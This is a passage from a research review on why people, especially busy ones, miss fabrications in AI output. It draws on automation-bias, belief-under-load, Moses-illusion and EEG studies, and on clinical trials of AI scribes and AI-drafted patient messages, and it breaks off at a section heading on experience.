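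Checking less did not lead students to miss more errors, a result Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call puzzling. They suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full effect of automation bias. Students may also have spent their few seconds on the right page and skipped the others. The share who opened the reference for the dangerous medicine did not differ significantly between simple and complex scenarios.

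With wrong alerts, 46% missed the error despite having opened the reference that would have exposed it, compared with 35% with no alerts. The 35% had no alerts to rely on, so they may have read the reference too quickly or not known enough to apply it.

### Load and multitasking in the reviews

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields and listed workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that influence automation bias. They thought all three put pressure on people's cognitive resources. These influences are plausible, but the list doesn't show how strong each one is.

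The usual view in aviation research has been that multitasking makes people miss automation failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that attention plays a central role both in automation bias and in complacency, which is the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise research showing that operators who have both manual and automated tasks tend to shift their attention to the manual ones. Eye-tracking studies found that operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. But operators remained complacent even when researchers moved the automated display to the centre of the screen.

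Most scenarios in the prescribing experiment involved only one task, and wrong alerts still misled most students. This doesn't fit the view that automation bias requires multitasking. Lyell and colleagues note that earlier studies had also found the bias in some single tasks and not in others. They suggest that it depends on how complex the automation is to verify, and that this complexity adds up when people do several tasks at once. On this account, someone with eight drug references to read may skip some even when they aren't busy, while someone with only one gauge to watch has no reason to skip a glance at it.

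Other experiments that Lyell and colleagues discuss had mixed results. In Bailey and Scerbo (2007), people did worse at monitoring raw numbers whose critical values they had to remember than at monitoring gauges with the danger zones marked. In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, doctors chose medicines for clinical cases of varying difficulty. Without computer advice, they made worse decisions on the difficult cases, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice.

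### Deadlines and second tasks with AI advice

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without an AI system's estimate. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own view of whether the figure was above 25% to the AI's. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but turned 38 right answers (about 7% of all the assisted estimates) into wrong ones.

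Time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy in that experiment (p = 0.19), nor did it significantly change the effect of AI help on accuracy (p = 0.46). But when experts followed wrong advice, they moved closer to it under time pressure. A measure of their dependence on the AI rose from 0.58 to 0.65, although this comparison is based on only 38 cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of AI advice in pathology, found a statistically significant increase in reliance under time pressure. It measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The study suggests that time pressure may make automation bias more severe, because experts under pressure align more closely with the AI's mistakes. Experts working alone also did markedly worse under time pressure, but the decline was less evident with AI help. Someone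 in a hurry who relies on an AI that is usually right may therefore do better overall and still miss more of its errors.

The most relevant chatbot experiments are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no assistant, while a faulty one lowered it by 15 points.

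The second experiment included 485 people. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, all of them had the assistant, and half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The deadline changed how well people did overall, and correct advice made up for some of the loss. Shaw and Nave report that faulty advice lowered accuracy with and without the deadline, so people can accept a wrong answer from a chatbot even when they aren't short of time. Finding out whether a deadline makes them do so more often requires comparing how much faulty advice lowered accuracy in the two groups.

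Dual-task experiments divide people's attention but leave them time to check, which a deadline may not. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) used this method with AI-cloned voices. While they listened, participants did a 1-back task, comparing each item with the one before it. The extra task made no significant difference to how well they spotted the clones.

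This is weak evidence that load doesn't matter. Only 11 of the 30 participants found it easier to judge the voices without the second task, and 6 found it easier with it, so the task may not have been demanding enough. Another possible explanation, suggested in the paper, is that the task occupied working memory while judging the voices required a different kind of attention. Checking a fabricated citation or a false claim of completed work would probably compete more directly with a memory task, because the reader has to keep the claim in mind while looking for evidence, but the experiment did not test this.

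Fabrications are harder to spot in more difficult material, but difficult material is not the same as a heavy workload. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex clinical cases. The paper links this drop to greater cognitive demands, but it could equally reflect missing knowledge, since a trainee who has never treated a rare disease may miss a false claim about it even with plenty of time.

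*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) proposes dual-task and time-limit experiments as future work. Cao registered a trial in August 2026 (*Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*) that varies both task difficulty and whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Because it varies both, the trial can show whether harder tasks make people more likely to follow any advice or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

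### Unable to check, or unwilling

Someone with two minutes before a meeting lacks the capacity to open six sources, while someone with a free afternoon could open them but may choose not to spend the effort. Either way, they will miss a fabricated citation. The person with the free afternoon will probably also say that the work was easy, so their answers to a workload questionnaire would make a miss seem unlikely.

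The flight simulator results are the clearest evidence that capacity matters. People caught failures very efficiently when watching the automation was their only task, and removing one task from people who had three helped them notice malfunctions faster. The pathology results are also consistent with limited capacity, since experts with less time to form their own judgement relied more on the AI's.

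The prescribing experiment is better evidence for unwillingness. The students had no deadline, the drug reference was easy to access, and the researchers had told them to use it. Many didn't, and those who overlooked dangerous medicines experienced less load than those who caught them. Shaw and Nave's first experiment also fits this explanation, because a faulty assistant misled people even though the experiment put them under no time pressure.

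Low load does not prove that these students were lazy, however, because nobody assigned them to it at random. They may have experienced little load because they did not check, or because they found no problem to deal with. Some may also have felt that checking a long list would be too much and given up early. In that case, high demands would have caused the miss even though the student's load ended up low.

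Workload can also influence the choice itself. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, a check would expose the error with probability q, and an unnoticed error costs L minutes to repair. On average, a check then saves

p × q × L

minutes, and is worth making only if it takes less time than that. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a check exposes half of the errors, and an error takes 30 minutes to put right, checking saves 45 seconds on average. A 20-second check is worthwhile, but a two-minute check isn't. For a busy person, a minute of checking also takes a minute from something more urgent, so even the 20-second check may no longer seem worth it. The person could still have made it. According to Merritt and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey thought that shifting attention away from automation could be rational in this way, particularly if the automation is highly reliable.

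But people don't seem to make this calculation accurately. In the 1992 report, the automation missed 2 of 16 malfunctions in each block for some participants in the constant group and 7 of 16 for others. The second set had far more to gain from watching the gauges, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how many malfunctions the two sets detected. With so few participants, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, detection was low across the constant group, even among people whose automation failed almost half the time. They seem to have developed a habit of not looking, which the group whose automation varied in reliability did not.

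In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them how they were doing, but faulty advice still made them less accurate. If people missed errors only because checking wasn't worth the effort, payment should have largely solved the problem. Some people may therefore have looked for the error and failed to find it, or never suspected one, and payment alone would not fix either problem.

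The evidence supports both explanations in different settings, and a single measure of workload isn't enough to tell them apart. The moderate NASA-TLX scores in Chen and Kristensson's study, for example, could come from users who had attention to spare and used it to check each edit, or from users who had stopped checking. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to assign extra work at random and record whether each user looked for evidence before accepting an output. If users with extra work look less often even though they have time to spare, they are saving effort. If they look just as often and still miss more errors, the extra work has probably reduced their ability to judge what they see.

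## Why does a busy reader accept a fabrication?

Psychologists have described at least five reasons readers miss false statements. A reader may believe the statement before doubting it, compare it too loosely with what they know, be focused on something else, expect errors to be rare, or have stopped checking a system that is usually right. A heavier workload clearly worsens only some of these problems, and most of the experiments did not involve AI.

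### Belief before doubt

Readers may believe a sentence as soon as they understand it. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) traces this idea to Spinoza. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people could understand a claim first and judge it afterwards. If Spinoza was right, rejecting a false statement is a second step that takes effort, and a reader who is interrupted before that step will go on believing the statement.

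Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone asked people to act as trial judges and read two crime reports, in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants also had to press a button whenever the digit 5 crawled across the screen. According to the essay site Read the Sequences, participants without the extra task recommended 7.03 years in prison for the crime that the red text exaggerated and 6.03 years for the one it downplayed. Those watching for 5s recommended 5.83 years for the downplayed crime and nearly twice as long for the exaggerated one. They also remembered more of the false statements as true. In another experiment, time pressure similarly affected how much people liked a student they had read false information about.

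A later version of the experiment had a different result. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to the crime reports, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half of them also counted every form of the French verb "avoir". The false statements influenced both groups about equally. Students judged the exaggerated crime more harshly by 0.48 standard deviations if they were counting verbs and by 0.57 if they weren't. Counting did worsen their memory, but for true and new statements as well as false ones.

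Pantazi and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 43 students that was almost identical to the original, using coloured text and a search for the digit 5. The effect of the false statements was 1.35 standard deviations with the digit task and 1.00 without it. That difference is in the direction Spinoza's account predicts, but it wasn't significant, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect of load. Participants responded correctly in only 18% of the digit trials, so some may have largely ignored the task. The two experiments are better evidence that false statements sway people who have no second task, even when each one is labelled as false.

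Other critics doubt that belief always comes first. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented facts, such as claims about an imaginary animal called a "glark". Readers know nothing about glarks, so they have no grounds for rejecting such a claim. *Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) repeated an experiment from *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) and added statements that were hard to believe. Readers seemed to treat these as false from the start. The usual choice between "true" and "false" may also exaggerate the bias, because undecided readers have no way to say so.

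*Belief*, a philosophical defence of Spinoza's view, replies that people reason from information they accepted under load, so it functions as a belief. That doesn't answer the result on implausible statements, which suggests that people evaluate at least some claims as they read them. But this evaluation offers little protection against fabrications, which are plausible by definition. The format of AI output may also strengthen the effect of fabrications. Pantazi and colleagues found that false statements had a stronger effect in a connected story than in a list, and assistants often write connected prose.

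#### Default trust

People may also accept a statement because it doesn't occur to them to doubt it. Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, draws partly on Gilbert's work and argues that people presume others are honest until something triggers suspicion. He considers this presumption useful because most people are honest most of the time and communication would be very difficult without it. In his first experiment on deception, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious tended to believe what they heard. People are generally poor at catching lies. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that they tell lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54% and identify fewer than half of the lies.

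*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares Levine's theory, in which people believe by default, with a rival account that has no default. In the rival account, people judge whether something is a lie or the truth by the same process, weighing the information they have by how revealing it seems. The two accounts predict much of the same behaviour. Under either one, a reader would accept a smooth, confident fabrication, since it gives them neither a reason for suspicion nor any revealing information.

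Levine's (2014) theory of default trust doesn't transfer directly to AI, however. It defines honest communication by the absence of deceptive intent, so an honest message can still be wrong. A user might believe that an assistant isn't trying to deceive them and still doubt its figures. The theory can explain why people accept fabrications only if they also assume that an honest assistant is accurate.

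According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, researchers have recently extended the idea of default trust to content from generative AI. In *Deception detection in educational AI*, a small study in Japan, most middle school pupils judged a robot truthful even when the researchers had given it deceptive content. Neither source shows that busy users are more trusting. A busy user may simply have fewer chances to notice a reason for suspicion.

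### A near match is enough

People can miss a wrong word even when they know the right one. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that their participants fell for 52.3% of the distorted questions, despite a warning that some questions might be distorted. The rate dropped to 26.5% when other participants judged similar claims as true or false.

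The change from questions to statements may not fully explain the drop. A table in Buttner (2002) shows that the first group saw each question on a computer for five seconds, while the second read the statements in a printed booklet, presumably at their own pace. In a third experiment, with questions in a booklet, the rate was 35.8%. Haste may therefore make the illusion worse, but this compares different experiments, and the first used only four distorted questions.

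The usual explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare a question with what they remember and stop when enough of it fits. Moses is an Old Testament figure like Noah, and the animals and the ark match the story, so the question seems fine. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, attribute the illusion to response bias rather than to poor sensitivity. If so, readers could catch more distortions by objecting more readily, but they would also reject more sound questions.

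In two experiments reported in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, participants relied less on the first answer that came to mind when a question was in a hard-to-read font. As a result, they noticed the distortion in a misleading question more often, but they also gave fewer correct answers to an undistorted question.

AI assistants write fluently whether or not they are right. *Why we believe chatbots* argues that users mistake this fluency for accuracy. This is plausible, but the font experiments support it only indirectly, because they changed the look of the letters and not the quality of the writing.

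Partial matching also requires the reader to know the correct fact. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) gives the example of readers who accept the Atlantic as the largest ocean and later show that they know it is the Pacific. Someone who reads an invented sales figure usually doesn't know the correct one, so they can check only whether the number is about the right size and is for the right product, and a good fabrication passes both checks.

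The error may also affect the reader later. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that failing to notice such errors harms memory, so a reader who knew the right answer may become less sure of it.

### Attention on something else

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, many people counting the passes in a basketball video don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. This can also happen in a cockpit. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an Eastern Airlines plane that crashed in clear weather. The crew was concentrating on a red warning light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

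Worryingly, a reader may look directly at the evidence against a fabrication and still accept it. Lyell and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which some people followed wrong advice from an automated system even though they had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Human factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". It may also have happened in the prescribing experiment, where many students opened the right drug reference and still missed the error.

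A reader may open a page that contradicts the advice and still miss the error for at least three reasons: they may not have registered the relevant line, may have registered it without comparing it with the advice, or may not have understood it. Researchers could distinguish these by asking readers straight afterwards what the page said. A reader who accepted the wrong figure but can repeat the correct one failed to compare them. Only a reader who can't recall the correct figure may not have registered it.

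False statements can also change a person's memory of the evidence. Pantazi and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues in which participants watched a video of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. Participants later remembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, whether or not they had been distracted. If this also applies to AI assistants, a user who reads an assistant's false claim that a chair is gone might later remember seeing an empty corner.

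A second task should make inattentional blindness more likely because it gives the person something else to concentrate on. Gouraud and colleagues cite research in which air traffic controllers passively monitoring traffic recalled less about it as the traffic increased. However, the brief interruptions in the prescribing experiment had no clear effect on missed errors.

### Errors that are rare

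Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Gouraud and colleagues describe a similar result from Manly and colleagues' test of sustained attention, in which people detected a much larger share of signals when signals were more likely.

This doesn't have to be carelessness. Suppose that a share p of an assistant's outputs is wrong, and that a user with sensitivity d' wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the standard signal detection model, the best criterion is

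c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

As errors become rarer, c rises, so the user should object less readily. The table shows the results for a user with a sensitivity of 2, considerably higher than the 1.15 in the earlier example.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Fabrications caught | Correct outputs rejected | Fabrications missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 79 of 500 |
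| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 76 of 200 |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 17 of 20 |

This user distinguishes correct output from errors equally well in all three rows. When errors become rare, the user misses most of them, but the total number of misses still drops. So if the rarity effect applies to AI output, a more accurate assistant would leave fewer undetected errors, but each remaining error would be more likely to go unnoticed.

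The best criterion depends on how much worse it is to miss a fabrication than to reject a correct output. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best criterion at an error rate of 2% falls to 0.79, and the user catches 58% of the fabrications. A lawyer checking citations for a court filing should therefore object much more readily than someone looking for a recipe, even if the assistant is equally reliable in both cases.

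It isn't clear that the effect carries over from images to text. Someone searching an image knows they are looking for something and must decide when to give up, whereas someone reading a summary usually wants to know what it says and isn't searching for errors. The evidence from outside image search is also mixed. In Pantazi and colleagues' third experiment, there were as many false statements as true ones and the bias towards believing them remained, so people can accept falsehoods even when they are common. A higher failure rate didn't clearly improve detection in the flight simulator either.

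The calculation doesn't include load, and rarity could affect even a reader with plenty of time. A busy reader might rely more on the expectation that the output is correct, because forming a clear impression of the output takes attention. In the model, that would appear as a lower d', which raises the best criterion further.

### Learned trust and a wandering mind

Experience with a system can also lead people to watch it less closely. According to Gouraud and colleagues, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and put less effort into monitoring. This frees their attention for other things, including thoughts unrelated to the task.

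Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no interaction with the system, their minds wandered more. They could have used the free time to plan the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters. Mind wandering is also common outside the cockpit, where people spend 24% to 60% of their time on it, according to studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues.

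People whose minds wander while reading understand less of the text and react less to difficulties in it, so they would probably be less likely to stop at a figure that doesn't make sense.

But mind wandering doesn't explain a busy reader's mistakes well, because it happens more often when a task is easy, long or monotonous. It better describes someone reading their fifth AI summary on a quiet afternoon. That would fit the prescribing experiment, where the students who missed errors were under less strain. A busy person may still have learned to trust the system, but the attention this frees goes to another task instead of to daydreams.

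The main objection is that cause and effect could run either way. Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge that complacency might free the mind to wander, or that a wandering mind might make people more prone to complacency, and they say more data are needed to decide.

AI assistants fail far more often than autopilots, which should give users less reason to trust them, but users can learn only from the errors they notice. If an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong and the user notices a third of the errors, the assistant will seem to be wrong only once in 30 answers.

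### What brain recordings add

Most of this evidence concerns aircraft, crime reports and trick questions, but Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded brain activity while people read actual AI fabrications. The 27 participants were mostly students. In each of 120 trials, they looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds per word, and then judged whether the sentence matched the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that handles both images and text, wrote the sentences, and half of them contained an invented object, attribute or relation.

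Participants answered 84.3% of trials correctly. The published accuracy rates for the three kinds of fabrication, between 86% and 91%, suggest that they caught about 88% of fabrications and wrongly rejected about 20% of accurate sentences. Their sensitivity was therefore about 2.0 and their criterion about −0.2, which means they were slightly too ready to object. This is the opposite of default trust, but the task was to look for mismatches, and mismatches were common. If the same people adjusted their criterion to an assistant's output in which 2% of sentences were wrong, they could miss most of the errors.

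#### The missing response

Zhu and colleagues measured the voltage on the scalp just after each word appeared and averaged it over many words to find the brain's typical response. They compared four time windows. Researchers associate the first two (50 to 280 milliseconds after the word appears) mainly with attention, the third (280 to 550) with fitting a word's meaning to its context, and the last (550 to 750) with re-evaluating something that doesn't fit.

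In every window, fabrications participants recognised evoked a stronger response than accurate words in at least some brain regions. The response to fabrications they missed did not differ significantly from the response to accurate words in any window or region.

Zhu and colleagues also trained software to identify fabrications from the recordings. They scored it by how often it ranked a random fabrication above a random accurate word, so guessing would score 50%. The best word-level score was 94% when participants had recognised the fabrication and 53% when they had missed it.

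Zhu and colleagues found no brain response to missed fabrications, but this result is uncertain because there were few of them to measure. Participants caught 88% of the 60 fabricated sentences, so each person missed only about 7. If each sentence contributed one word, the average for missed fabrications would be almost three times as noisy as the average for recognised ones. The researchers calculate that they would probably have detected a medium-to-large difference between missed fabrications and accurate words, but could have overlooked a smaller one. In the second time window, the p-values for this difference were just under .08 in three of the seven brain regions, before correction for multiple tests.

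In the third window, missed fabrications did not differ significantly from either recognised ones or accurate words. Zhu and colleagues take the similarity to recognised fabrications to suggest that participants may have registered the conflict subconsciously. But there were too few misses to tell whether the response to them was like the response to recognised fabrications, like the response to accurate words, or somewhere in between.

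#### What caused the misses

The recordings can't show why participants missed a fabrication, because Zhu and colleagues sorted the words by the answers participants gave afterwards. The missing response might explain the wrong answer, or it might be what overlooking an error looks like in a recording. For example, a participant who had forgotten how many dogs were in the photograph would have had no mismatch to respond to.

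Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent AI text may fail to trigger people's fact-checking processes, but they did not compare fluent text with clumsy text. Readers may also miss fabrications because their attention lapses. Some differences between recognised and missed fabrications appeared within 120 milliseconds, before the window that researchers associate with meaning, so they could reflect how alert the participant was at that moment rather than a reaction to the false word.

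The experiment also gave readers no second task, so it can't show whether being busy weakens the response. Zhu and colleagues list multitasking among the features of real life that it doesn't capture. To find out, researchers would have to give a second task to a randomly chosen group of readers and include many more fabrications that people are likely to miss.

### An invented figure in a meeting

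Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise a long report on customer service and reads the summary while a colleague is presenting. According to the summary, complaints fell by 18% after a new returns policy. The report covers both complaints and the policy but does not include that figure.

The manager understands the sentence and, if Spinoza was right, already believes it. Then the colleague's question distracts her before she can doubt it. Pantazi and colleagues' results suggest that the figure might have influenced her even without the interruption. It also fits what she knows, since the company introduced the policy to reduce complaints and 18% is a believable drop. She remembers no correct figure that could contradict it.

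She may still open the report, but if she scans the page on complaints while listening for her name, she could look straight at a chart that shows no decline and not take it in. Or she may leave the report closed because the last 20 summaries seemed fine. She has come to believe that errors are rare, although she wouldn't know about any she missed.

Any one of these failures is enough for her to accept the figure. If she repeats the 18% to her colleagues, nobody can tell from this whether she never doubted it, matched it too loosely or overlooked the chart. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments also don't show which of these failures misled people.

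Most of the links in the example are inferences from research on other material:

| Link in the example | Main evidence | Status for AI output |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the figure before she can doubt it | Crime reports with labelled statements; the effect of load did not replicate in Pantazi and colleagues' experiments | Inferred |
| Nothing makes her suspicious | Research on lies between people | A small study of pupils and a robot, which concerned honesty and not busy users |
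| The figure fits well enough | Moses questions | Inferred |
| The fluent text hides the error | Questions in easy and difficult fonts | Argued in *Why we believe chatbots*, but inferred from other material |
| She sees the chart without registering it | Studies of automated advice and monitoring | Inferred; Zhu and colleagues' recordings are compatible with lapses of attention |
| She expects errors to be rare | Image search and tests of sustained attention | Inferred |
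| She has learned to trust the assistant | Flight simulators and reports from aviation | Inferred |
| The false figure evokes no clear response in her brain | Zhu and colleagues' recordings | Tested with AI descriptions of photographs, but not with busy readers |

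## How often do fabrications get past people who use AI tools for real work and daily life?

In one simulation, doctors let through about two-thirds of the AI-drafted messages that contained serious errors. It is hard to say whether people in other jobs do as badly, because few studies plant errors in realistic work or check the output independently. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and much of that from simulations.

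### Replies to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

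In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about these doctors.

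The miss rate is uncertain because the sample was small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. The doctors may also have noticed errors but been reluctant to change the drafts. In real practice, they might take more care because a patient could come to harm. But 22% of the drafts in the study were faulty, and doctors might miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

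The doctors missed most of the errors, yet in a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their cognitive workload and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The medical students who missed prescribing errors similarly reported less strain.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention burnout, workload, and the possibility that a plausible answer stops a doctor from considering other diagnoses. The experiment varied none of these, so it can't show which mattered most.

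Careful editing may also cancel out the benefit of a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply themselves. If so, doctors who use drafts to save time have a reason not to check them closely.

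#### Errors of omission

The replies about the blood clot and the sick child were dangerous mainly because of what they left out. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the missing ketoacidosis. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, say that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

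The evidence on how often fabrications get past users is mixed. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Biro and colleagues that used planted errors and found that doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. If this is the study of patient messages, the comparison is based on only four errors, and doctors missed both kinds most of the time.

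### Notes written by AI scribes

Clinicians review and approve the notes that AI scribes draft from their consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation, report that 31.3% of 565 scribe notes had at least one verified failure. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the three scribes studied also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

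Fabrication rates look lower when researchers count sentences instead of whole notes. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, gives rates of around 1–3% from studies with relatively low figures, and O´Kane and colleagues cite 1.47% of note sentences. But if each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being fabricated, a 40-sentence note would have a 45% chance of containing at least one fabrication. In the research that O´Kane and colleagues cite, 44% of fabricated sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. By the same calculation, about 23% of 40-sentence notes would contain such a sentence.

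Notes written by people contain errors too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Many of the discrepancies were missing facts, which a concise note can legitimately leave out. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI omitted less than clinicians but added more extraneous detail and fabrications. Clinicians who switch to an AI scribe may therefore have to watch for a different kind of error.

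#### What clinicians catch

Clinicians are better placed than most chatbot users to catch fabrications because they were present at the consultation. If the notes of a telephone consultation record a chest examination, the doctor can tell that it never happened by reading that line and thinking about it, without checking another source.

In notes made with speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to O´Kane and colleagues. This reduction of almost 90% is the most encouraging result, and compares with the third of faulty messages that Biro's doctors corrected. Misheard words may be easier to catch because they often make a sentence sound odd, whereas a language model's errors tend to read smoothly. But the studies also differed in their reviewers and material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluent text.

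Evidence from everyday use depends mostly on what clinicians notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British GPs, 141 of whom were using scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care, which may be true of the errors they found but doesn't account for any they missed.

Among the GPs, 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. The second group may have had better notes, lower standards or less time to read. Corrections are also a poor measure of detected errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and test details, but also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text to other sections.

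Users may formally assess little of an AI tool's output. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot study in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for errors such as fabrications and omissions. Because the physicians did the rating, any fabrication they missed would have made the scribe appear safer than it was.

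#### What a check costs

In simulations covered by O'Kane and colleagues' review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a clinician who sees 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half of editing. Several studies also found that notes got longer after clinicians started using scribes, even when the clinicians spent less time writing. Longer notes give clinicians more to check and a stronger incentive to skim.

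Notes are harder to check after a delay. Some products automatically delete the recording and transcript, which protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what they said. A clinician who reviews the note at the end of the day may then have only their memory to check it against. Another doctor who reads the note a year later has no memory of the visit and is likely to treat an invented examination as real.

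Clinicians have good reasons to use AI scribes despite these risks. In the largest multi-site survey in O'Kane and colleagues' review, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. However, the survey did not measure undetected errors, so it cannot show whether less exhausted clinicians sign fewer false notes.

Clinicians also cannot leave the checking to another AI model. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a model read the transcript and the note to look for problems. None reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete notes.

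### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Training in the use of AI doesn't necessarily protect doctors from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

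The group given faulty recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning scores, which also covered their evidence and proposed tests, averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the faulty group were sound. If the averages cover all six patients and both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the three altered cases fell by about 29 percentage points, to roughly 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

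The trial measured doctors' diagnoses, not whether they noticed ChatGPT's errors. A doctor might notice an error and still not find the right diagnosis, or might reach the right diagnosis without reading ChatGPT's recommendation. The trial also doesn't show whether a deadline makes doctors more vulnerable to these errors, because both groups had the same amount of time.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, with 72 AI-trained doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. The trial tested an aid for reducing automation bias, so both groups received three faulty recommendations. Because no group received only sound advice, the trial can't show how much harm the errors did.

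#### Does experience help?

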